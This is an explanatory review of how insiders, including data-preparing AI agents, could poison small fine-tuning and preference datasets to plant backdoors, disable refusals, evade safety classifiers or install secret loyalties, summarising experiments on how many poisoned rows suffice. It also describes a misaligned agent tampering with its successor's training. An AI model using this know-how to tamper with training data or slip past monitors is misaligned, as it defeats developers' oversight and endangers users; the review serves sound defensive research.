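# Small fine-tuning and preference datasets as targets for insiders

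## Post-training datasets and the insiders who can change them

Pretraining gives a large language model its knowledge by fitting it to trillions of words of web pages, code and scientific writing. This stage takes most of the computing and produces a program that continues text. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it teaches the program to behave as an assistant. Post-training datasets are much smaller, and they consist of rows that somebody wrote, generated, edited or approved for the purpose.

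Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how the finished model behaves. Anybody who can publish a web page can try it on pretraining data. Post-training data mostly stays on a developer's own systems, so the most likely poisoner there is an insider. An insider here means anyone or anything working through legitimate access to the data, including an employee, a contractor, someone using a stolen account, or an AI agent that prepares data. The risk depends on how few rows an insider would have to change to give a model a hidden behaviour, and on whether anyone would notice.

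### From text predictor to assistant

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models in enough detail that a reader can follow the training of one of them, with 7 billion parameters, from start to finish. The team pretrained it on about 22 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then continued on more carefully chosen text. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that succeed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers to example prompts, used 250 billion tokens. A brief final stage used preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better, to stop the model from falling into repetitive loops. The SFT stage used only about 1% as many tokens as pretraining, but that is still far more text than in many poisoning experiments, which use a few thousand rows.

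*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses an example to show what post-training changes. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, a pretrained model gave the right name but went on to write about executive orders, a gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar. A post-trained model answered in two sentences.

A row of an SFT dataset has two parts, a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$. Training lowers this loss, summed over the rows:

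$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to that token. If that probability is already high, the loss is near zero. If it is low, the loss is large and training adjusts the weights to raise it. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, harmless or authorised, so training treats whatever answer is in the row as correct.

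Preference data compares whole answers. Each row holds a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, so it also shows the model what to avoid. Developers use these rows in two ways.

The older way trains a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the usual assumption is that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

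$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, while an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices become probable. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

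Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate scorer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train the language model on the pairs themselves, with a loss for each row of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

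where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near that copy. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the copy, by more than it raises the rejected one's.

In DPO, a poisoned row trains the assistant directly. With a reward model, the row affects the assistant indirectly, by changing how the reward model scores answers written later. In both cases a poisoner may not need to write anything, since swapping the labels on two existing answers reverses what the row teaches.

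People no longer write most rows by hand. *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model, went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and its SFT data included synthetic examples with long reasoning. The K2 Team drew the preference pairs for its 7-billion-parameter model from the model's own looping outputs. Whoever sets up such a pipeline effectively controls all the data it produces.

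### A backdoor in miniature

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen condition, called the trigger, is present in its input. In a harmless invented example, an assistant answers in German whenever the user's name is Michael and otherwise behaves as its developer intended.

Suppose the SFT dataset has 50,000 rows. An insider picks 100 of them, edits each prompt so that the user introduces himself as Michael, and replaces each answer with a German one. Those 100 rows are poisoned examples, and the other 49,900 are clean examples. The poison count is 100 and the poison fraction is 0.2%. If the developer doubles the dataset by adding clean rows, the count stays at 100 but the fraction halves to 0.1%. To test the attack, someone asks the model 200 questions as Michael. If it answers 180 of them in German, the attack success rate is 90%. A careful tester would also ask questions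 as Michelle and as Peter. If the model answers those in German too, ordinary users will soon report the fault.

An insider can plant the same backdoor through preference data. In each poisoned example, the prompt comes from Michael, one answer is in German and the other is in English, and the German answer is labeled as preferred.

A name is one of the simplest triggers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that researchers have moved from single tokens to long text templates, topics and cues in another language, and proposed treating a trigger as a class of conditions instead of one string. Such triggers are harder for a reviewer to find. A search for odd words can miss a backdoor that depends on a topic, because it may contain only ordinary words.

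Poison count and poison fraction should have separate names because a tiny fraction of a large dataset can still be thousands of poisoned rows. A large dataset may also contain discrepancies that nobody would think of as an attack. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 paper gives 939,104 prompts for its SFT mixture, but the released dataset has 939,344. The 240-row difference is presumably due to bookkeeping, but it is more than twice the poison count in the Michael example.

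### What an insider has that an outsider lacks

An outsider can plant text on the web but cannot control whether it survives filtering or ends up in a training run. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this "spray and pray". It can still work. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor in 0.1% of the pretraining data survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In a model with 4 billion parameters, it fired on roughly 92% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary part of the user's request, and on 10% when the trigger was a rare string in an unrelated task. With 0.0005% of the data poisoned (2,500 documents), the rate for the rare string fell to 1.4%, measured in a single run.

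An insider can avoid most of this waste. The first advantage is knowing which datasets go into the mixture, in what proportions, and what the filters remove. Banerjee and Aarne note that someone who can examine the filters can also prepare data to pass them. They think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web data, since people expect attacks from the web more than from colleagues, but they offer no measurements to support this judgement.

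The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that tampering is most likely to succeed at the end of training, because no later stage remains to wear it away. But it adds that developers keep updating models after release, so an attacker cannot rely on any stage being the last.

An insider who works on post-training data also has a legitimate reason to edit it. People in that job change rows routinely, so a late correction to a few dozen examples looks like careful work. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, consider why an insider might poison data instead of inserting a line of malicious code that could have the same effect. They suggest that data may be easier to alter unnoticed, because wrong labels are subtle and there may be no standard review process for data as there is for code.

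Finally, the insider may help decide whether the data passes review. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives for this reason. A senior leader can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence an internal review.

Outsiders can also have some influence on post-training. As Banerjee and Aarne note, some developers train models on users' ratings, and a group of users could try to steer a model by rating bad answers highly. But such a group can't control the data mixture or see what happens to its ratings.

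### Four kinds of insider

Employees differ in their access and authority. An engineer on the post-training team has direct access to the data and training code but needs others to accept the change. An executive has authority and cover but may never have opened the dataset, and would probably need help changing it. Employees also have a lot to lose. Banerjee and Aarne expect the threat of criminal prosecution to deter some, though they concede that US law is clearest when a foreign government is involved. As far as they know, no court has tested computer-fraud law on an authorised employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

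Contractors supply many of the example answers and rankings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate an outside supplier's workforce. A contractor usually sees only a slice of the data and knows little about the rest. This would seriously hinder an attacker if success depended on the fraction of the data that was poisoned, but much less if it depended on the number of poisoned examples.

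An outsider who steals an employee's account has that employee's permissions until someone detects the intrusion. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case set in 2028, in which foreign operatives phish several engineers, use the access to learn how the company filters its data, and then plant material that will pass the filters in public code repositories. Because no employee in the story is disloyal, vetting staff would not have helped, though monitoring account behavior might have.

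AI agents are the newest kind of insider. An agent that writes, cleans or grades training rows can alter them without breaking in, because its task already involves changing them. It might tamper with them on its own initiative. Banerjee and Aarne describe a misaligned agent, one with goals its developer did not intend, that tampers with its successor's training. They judged in 2026 that models probably still lacked the ability to do this. An agent might also tamper on a person's orders. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that automated researchers will become the usual means of installing a hidden loyalty, because the work is technically awkward for one person. The essay describes this as somewhat reassuring, because the person has to instruct the agent in more or less plain language, and the developer can keep and read those instructions.

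A foreign intelligence service can recruit the employee, infiltrate the contractor or steal the account, so it does not need a separate category here.

### What the insider might want

One aim is to switch off refusals. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a password that removes a model's safeguards, so that it follows any instructions that come after. The note ranks this as much less dangerous than hidden loyalties but says it may be much harder to defend against. It could also do more damage than ordinary access to an unrestricted model, because the password might work on the AI monitors that would otherwise report the attack. Requiring a password keeps the benefit private. Without one, refusals weaken for everybody, and testers can see that. Refusals can also weaken without an attacker, since Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning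 on purely benign examples can damage a model's safety training.

Another target is the safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests for dangerous content. An insider can poison its training data with harmful requests that contain the trigger and are labeled "harmless". Bowers and colleagues built such a backdoor with about 32 examples, whether the training set had roughly 8,000 or 33,000 rows. Developers judge a classifier mainly by asking testers to get past it, and testers have no obvious way to find a trigger that only the insider knows.

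The most ambitious aim is to give the model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state, or an executive at the company that built the model. A bias that the developer has written into its published rules doesn't count, because it is disclosed. A loyalty may need a password or may operate all the time, and the action may be fixed in advance or left to the model's judgement. The Michael backdoor is a simple case in which one condition triggers one fixed response.

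Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, to encourage users towards extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of a suitable kind. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 1 in 40 of those that nearly met it. The training set used 60,237 conversations, whereas a backdoor with a fixed trigger reached nearly 100% with fewer than 1,000 samples under matched conditions. The loyalty persisted when Lamerton and Roger added ordinary chat until the poisoned conversations made up only 3.125% of the data, but poisoned samples still appeared about 48,000 times in training.

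Defenders can list the likely principals of a secret loyalty, which they can't do for arbitrary triggers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are around 25 high-priority principals, few enough to test one by one. Lamerton and Roger's results support this approach only weakly. Their fixed sets of audit prompts found nothing when the auditor didn't know the principal's name. When the auditor did know it, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model and in few or none on others. The untrained models produced no hits, so even a few hits would be informative if someone checked the transcripts by hand, as the experimenters did.

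An insider who wants to plant a plain trigger seems to need only a few examples, which gives a reviewer fewer chances to find one. Instilling a broad loyalty probably takes many more examples, with content that is harder to explain away. But reading rows one at a time may not reveal what they teach. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that could fail to install a backdoor on their own but did so reliably when surrounded by clean examples of the same task and format.

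## Why a small dataset can change a model's behaviour

### A thousand good answers

The early evidence that a very small dataset can reshape a model comes from legitimate attempts to save effort. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, while other developers were using tens of thousands to millions. They picked 750 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 more examples themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all kept the tone of a helpful assistant.

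To evaluate LIMA, crowd workers compared two models' answers to each of 300 prompts and picked the better answer or declared a tie. LIMA's answers won or tied against GPT-4's in 43% of cases and against Google Bard's in 58%. They also tended to beat the answers of Alpaca, which started from the same base model and was trained on 52,000 examples.

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had one question and one answer. In ten live chats, the model failed in 15 of its 42 replies. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, which made up 3% of the new dataset, trained the base model again from the start, and repeated the chats. The new model failed in 1 of its 46 replies, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The team graded its own model on a small test, but the change is too large to be due to chance.

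Adding more data of a kind the model had already seen had much less effect. When Zhou and colleagues made a smaller model's training set up to 16 times larger by adding similar forum answers, the quality of its replies levelled off. The effect of an extra example seems to depend on whether the rest of the dataset already covers the same thing. Jha (2023), in *LIMIT*, also found that 1,000 to 6,000 examples were enough for good performance in two other open models.

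Zhou and colleagues explained this with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. The pretraining data includes text by patient experts, sarcastic strangers and people writing in German, and the model can continue text in any of those styles, so fine-tuning mostly has to select one.

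### A thousand worked problems

Tone might be unusually easy to select. In 2025 two teams tried the same approach on competition mathematics, which requires long chains of reasoning. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open, already post-trained model, and tested the resulting models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Training a model on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised its score on a 30-problem test from 26.7% to 50.0%, or to 56.7% when the team forced it to think for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one more correct answer than the 50.0% result. Training on a random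 1,000 gave 36.7%, so the selection probably mattered, although a test this short leaves wide margins of error.

Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions that Muennighoff and colleagues used reached the right answer, according to their own automatic grading. They knowingly kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. They suggest that the model already had the ability from pretraining and that the examples activated it. This complicates dataset review, because a reviewer who checked every answer would have found more than 400 errors, none of them planted, in a dataset that did what its makers wanted.

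*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 problems to raise the score from 16.5% to 57.1%. (The two teams' figures for the same untrained model differ by ten points, presumably because they scored it differently.) Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, reached only 10.0% after training on the same problems. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's pretraining, which contained better mathematics and code. The comparison supports them, but the models also had different post-training, which could explain part of the gap.

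Later work supports the basic finding but limits when it applies. The review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a revised LIMO with 800 examples and adds that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best on larger models. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) derives theoretical conditions under which a small selected dataset beats the full one. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, keeping the hardest examples is best when data is plentiful relative to the number of input dimensions, and keeping the easy ones is best when it is scarce.

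Developers who want the highest scores still use far more data. In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison, a model fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning examples scored 72.6% on the same contest. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists open reasoning datasets of 1.2 million and 5.5 million examples.

### What a small dataset leaves out

In its strong form, the hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes only style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics. The model trained on task examples gave far more correct answers. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the mathematics problems, it preferred those of the LIMA-style model, many of which were wrong. This also weakens the original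 evidence for the hypothesis, because LIMA's headline figures came from the same kind of preference judgement, in which wrong answers can evidently be preferred for their style.

Part of the dispute is about words. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and they replace both with a measurable quantity:

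$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use a model with weights $\theta$. The length includes any training data the program carries. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks, access to a pretrained model reduces the program needed from very long to short. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built actual programs, whose lengths are upper limits on it. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and programs of about 151 kilobytes performed strongly on some of them. That is about as much text as 50 examples of LIMA's average length, at roughly four characters a token.

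They also found that a model fresh from pretraining could need megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best performance, and that post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. Post-training therefore has a large effect, even if much of it consists of making existing abilities easy to reach. An insider who alters one of the last datasets benefits from all the untampered training before it.

Models trained on small datasets have shown specific weaknesses. According to *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), LIMO's model was the worst of those compared at recovering from reasoning that had gone off track, though it reasoned decently on its own. Smaller models trained on 600 or 800 examples varied widely in this ability from one saved version to another, even when their benchmark scores were similar. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) started from LIMO's data, found that the main weakness was formal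 logic and algorithmic tasks, and so added mathematics and code until the dataset held about 100,000 examples. LIMA's training data included 13 examples of refusing a bad request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit.

A planted behaviour may not need most of what small datasets fail to teach. For example, a pretrained model needs no new knowledge to answer users named Michael in German, because it can already recognise a name and write German. A loyalty that requires judgement in unfamiliar situations is closer to what small datasets teach badly. Lamerton and Roger needed tens of thousands of conversations to train such a loyalty.

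### Ten bad answers

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how little data it takes to undo safety training. They took two assistants that normally refused harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and fine-tuned each on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

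| Harmful examples in fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents, and the one on Llama-2 took five updates to the weights. Ten examples can't have taught a model how to fulfil all 330 requests, so the models must have had most of that ability beforehand and lost only their tendency to refuse.

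Fine-tuning on data with no harmful content also weakened refusals. One pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Ten harmless examples that trained the model to be obedient raised it from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data also failed to block the 100 openly harmful examples, although GPT-4, acting as the grader, gave each of them the worst score. These results are for models and safeguards from 2023.

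*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises findings that post-training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and the tokens that mark its style. Other studies it cites suggest that refusals depend on a few directions in the model's internal activity, or on small groups of components. If so, a few examples that all push the model the same way could undo a lot of safety training, because little in the model would need to change.

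Every row in Qi and colleagues' harmful datasets was bad, whereas an insider would have to hide a few bad rows among thousands of good ones. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones undid much of the damage, cutting GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%.

They then used the same numbers of examples to train a model with a backdoor. They put a trigger in each of the 100 harmful requests and left it out of 100 others, which they paired with refusals. The resulting model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, so it would have looked almost as safe as the original in testing. With the trigger, the rate was 63.3%. The refusal examples did much less to prevent harmful answers when the trigger was present.

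### Why the count can matter more than the fraction

A model with only two adjustable numbers shows how this can happen. It is an illustration, and far simpler than any language model. Take the backdoor in which an assistant answers Michael in German. Let $z$ be 1 if the user is called Michael and 0 otherwise, and let the probability of a German answer be

$$p = \sigma(a + bz)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The number $a$ is the general tendency to answer in German, and $b$ is the trigger weight, the extra push that the name gives. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer in a training row is German and 0 if it is English. With the usual loss, $-\log p$ for a German row and $-\log(1-p)$ for an English one, each row changes the two numbers by

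$$\Delta a = \eta\,(y - p), \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,(y - p)\,z$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

A clean row comes from someone not called Michael, so $z = 0$ and $\Delta b = 0$. Clean rows teach the model not to answer in German by default, but they can't reduce the trigger weight $b$. A poisoned row has $z = 1$ and $y = 1$, so it raises $b$ by $\eta(1-p)$.

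Suppose $a$ starts at −5, which gives everyone a 0.7% chance of a German answer, while $b$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1. If $a$ stays fixed, Michael's chance of a German answer rises to 1.8% after 10 poisoned rows, about 37% after 50, about 79% after 100, and about 93% after 200. These figures are the same whether the dataset also has 5,000 clean rows or 5 million, although the poison fraction for 100 rows falls from about 2% to 0.002%. The row counts depend on an arbitrary learning rate, so they don't show how many rows a real attack needs.

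If $a$ can move, clean rows have an indirect effect. They keep lowering the general tendency, which gives the trigger weight more to overcome. But each clean row lowers $a$ in proportion to the remaining chance of an unwanted German answer, which soon becomes tiny. One pass over 50,000 clean rows takes $a$ from −5 to about −8.5, and 100,000 take it only to about −9.2. If the poisoned rows come afterwards and $a$ then stays fixed, an insider who wants a 50% success rate needs about 95 of them in the first case and 102 in the second, so doubling the clean data adds only about seven rows. The classifier backdoor that Bowers and colleagues built likewise took about as many poisoned examples in the larger training set as in the smaller one.

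All this assumes that clean rows lack the trigger. Suppose the dataset has 100 poisoned rows and 100 clean rows in which a user named Michael gets an English answer. The clean rows now push $b$ down, and with enough training the model ends up answering Michael in German half the time. With 900 such clean rows, it does so one time in ten. The strength of the backdoor therefore depends on the fraction of poisoned rows among those that contain the trigger. This gives an insider a reason to choose a trigger that rarely occurs in the data, and a defender who guesses the trigger can weaken the backdoor by adding clean rows that contain it.

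### Where the illustration breaks down

A real network represents the name Michael through many parameters that also serve other names, rather than through a single weight, so a clean row can affect the backdoor without containing the trigger. The small model can imitate this if a user called Michelle counts as $z = 0.3$. Once 100 poisoned rows have raised $b$ to about 6.3, Michelle has a 4% chance of getting a German answer, and each clean row in which she gets an English one lowers $b$ slightly. A thousand such rows would push $b$ down about 60% as strongly as another pass over the 100 poisoned rows would push it up. A larger network could instead learn to tell the two names apart, which would weaken the downward push and make the backdoor more specific to Michael.

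Sharing can also help the insider. Clarke and colleagues found clean rows that helped to install a backdoor, although in the two-number model a clean row never strengthens the trigger.

The training schedule also matters. The calculation assumes that the developer goes through the whole dataset, so adding clean rows does not change how often the model is trained on each poisoned row. If the developer instead stops after a fixed number of steps, adding clean rows means that the model is trained on fewer poisoned ones, and the poisoned fraction then matters directly. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including any that carry the trigger. More clean rows mean more steps and so more shrinkage, but this is usually a weak defence in a short run. With the settings that Zhou and colleagues used for LIMA, weight decay would shrink a weight by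 less than 0.05% over the whole of training.

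## Experiments that count poisoned fine-tuning examples

The two-number model predicts that a larger dataset hardly raises the number of poisoned rows an insider needs, as long as the added clean rows lack the trigger. To test this on a real language model, researchers have to train it many times with the same number of poisoned rows but different amounts of clean data.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attack on T5, an older Google model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, credits that work with showing that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat an arbitrary word or phrase as negative. It adds that neither that study nor the later post-training studies it reviewed varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and that many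 reported only the fraction of data that was poisoned. Nobody could tell from such results whether 100 examples would still work in a dataset a hundred times larger.

### The same poison in 1,000 or 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They wanted it to go on refusing unless the request contained a trigger. Each dataset mixed three kinds of example:

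- harmless instructions with ordinary answers
- harmful questions without the trigger, followed by a refusal
- harmful questions with the trigger, followed by a harmful answer

The team poisoned only the examples with the trigger. They always included as many refusals as poisoned examples and varied the number of harmless examples, so the clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They trained the model for one pass over the shuffled data. Before training, they discarded any harmful question that Llama already answered, since answers to those questions would not show that the poisoning had worked.

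Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply complied or refused. These judgments gave the attack success rate and two other measures. Clean accuracy is the share of requests without a trigger on which the tested model behaved normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for requests containing something that resembles the trigger, such as questions from Michelle when the trigger is Michael.

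Increasing the clean data a hundredfold had very little effect on attack success. Souly and colleagues summarised the Llama runs with a fitted curve:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \times n^{-(0.86^{\beta})}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset and $\beta$ is the poison count. As $\beta$ grows, $0.86^{\beta}$ shrinks towards zero, so the size of the dataset matters less, and success levels off at 86%. With 10 poisoned examples, the curve gives 19% in a dataset of 1,000 and 7% in a dataset of 100,000. With 20 it gives 61% and 49%, and with 50 it gives 86% and 85%. Reaching a given success rate takes only three or four more poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 than in one of 1,000. If success depended on the fraction of examples poisoned, it would take a hundred times as many.

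The curve only summarizes the range the team tested, and they warn that other formulas could fit the same points. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, exceeded the curve's ceiling. It complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests and refused every harmful request without a trigger. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so a tester who happened to try something close to the trigger would occasionally have seen it misbehave.

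### A German backdoor in GPT-3.5

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. One backdoor, very similar to the Michael example, was meant to make the model answer an English question in German if the trigger followed the question. The clean data consisted of English questions with English answers. Attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the largest dataset, that is less than 0.1% of the examples.

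The German runs help address a weakness in the Llama runs, which always included one refusal for each poisoned example. Half of the harmful questions in the Llama training data therefore had a harmful answer, however much harmless data surrounded them. A developer's safety data might contain thousands of refusals, and the Llama runs don't show that 50 poisoned examples would overcome those. In the German runs, every clean example was an ordinary question like the poisoned ones, but without the trigger. Adding more of these should have worked against the backdoor fairly directly, yet it made little difference. This only partly answers the objection, because developers put much more deliberate effort into training models to refuse than into training them to answer in English.

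GPT-3.5 also learned to comply with triggered harmful requests. The amount of clean data again had little effect, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. Souly and colleagues couldn't determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

The learning rate had a much bigger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples in the German experiment, cutting the rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower rates. The two-number model predicts that a sixteenfold cut in the rate would require about sixteen times as many poisoned examples, but the German experiment required only 4.5 times as many. A developer could make a backdoor harder to install by lowering the learning rate, but the model would also learn less from the clean data.

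### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout

In all the runs described so far, the poisoned examples were spread randomly through the data. Souly and colleagues also tried putting them, together with their matching refusals, at the very start or the very end of Llama's fine-tuning. Examples placed at the start mostly failed, because training on the harmless data that followed largely removed the backdoor. When placed at the end, 100 poisoned examples worked well but 20 did not.

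The amount of clean data did matter when the poisoned examples came last. The model needed fewer of them to learn the backdoor after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suspect that the clean training shifts the weights to where the backdoor is harder to learn. The two-number model has a small effect in the same direction, because training on clean examples first lowers the general tendency that the trigger has to overcome.

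Many developers reduce the learning rate as training goes on. When Souly and colleagues reduced it steadily, poisoned examples placed at the end of training were ineffective, presumably because the model was barely changing by then. Shuffled poisoned examples worked about as well as before. Shuffling is normal practice and was also the most effective arrangement for the attack, so an insider gains little from controlling the order.

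The attack's success may depend on how many separate updates include some poison. In a related pretraining experiment, the team packed many poisoned samples into each batch, the group of examples behind a single update, and backdooring the model then took more poisoned samples in total. The same paper's main pretraining result, that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, also fits the idea that success depends on a count.

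A different team, Tan, Huang and Li (2025), reports a similar plateau in *The 'Sure' Trap*, a preprint from the company hydrox.ai. They trained Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to give a short fixed reply to requests containing a trigger, using between 5 and 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. With about 50 or more poisoned examples, the models gave the reply almost every time, whatever the size of the dataset.

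The poisoned answers in that experiment contained nothing harmful, yet the Llama models went on to produce harmful content in response to 60% to 80% of triggered requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the same reply just as reliably but stopped after giving it. Enough poisoned examples to teach a model a reply may therefore not be enough to cause the harm an insider wants. Tan and colleagues also used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples, so their Llama results share the weakness in Souly and colleagues' design.

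### Thirty-two examples in a safety classifier

A classifier gives a single verdict on each request, so a backdoor only has to change that verdict. Bowers and colleagues studied constitutional classifiers, which are trained on data generated from written rules about forbidden content. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model, to flag requests that could help someone cause biological harm. The training sets had roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples, and the team added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned ones. They ran each combination three times, choosing different examples to poison each time.

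With 32 poisoned examples, nearly every harmful request containing the trigger got past the classifier at all three dataset sizes. Those examples made up about 0.1% of the largest set. The poison counts tested were too far apart to reveal a small effect of dataset size. But 32 examples were enough even though the larger sets, unlike those in the Llama experiments, presumably also contained more correctly labeled harmful requests.

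Bowers and colleagues then repeated the attack using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Anthropic's internal data for a classifier covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With 32 poisoned examples, 67 of 100 triggered requests got past the classifier, and with 128, all 100 did. Because they tested only 100 requests, the true rate with 32 examples could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 75%. They also trained only one classifier at each count, and a second training run might change the rate by more than that. The two experiments used different training data, so the lower rate doesn't show that Haiku resists poisoning better than Qwen.

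In some of these experiments, the poisoned classifiers withstood ordinary attacks about as well as clean ones, so a developer's robustness tests might not have revealed the backdoor. The trigger's wording gave the classifier a plausible reason not to flag the request. A meaningless trigger, which the team did not try, might take more than 32 examples to learn.

### Ten examples and no trigger phrase

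The lowest count, 10 poisoned examples, comes from *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which the trigger is a type of task. Sun, Suri and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks plus the 10 poisoned examples from a different task. In the main experiment, that task was to write a poem from a title. The poisoned poems mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a particular year or a country in a particular region. The attack counted as successful if the model's new poems did the same.

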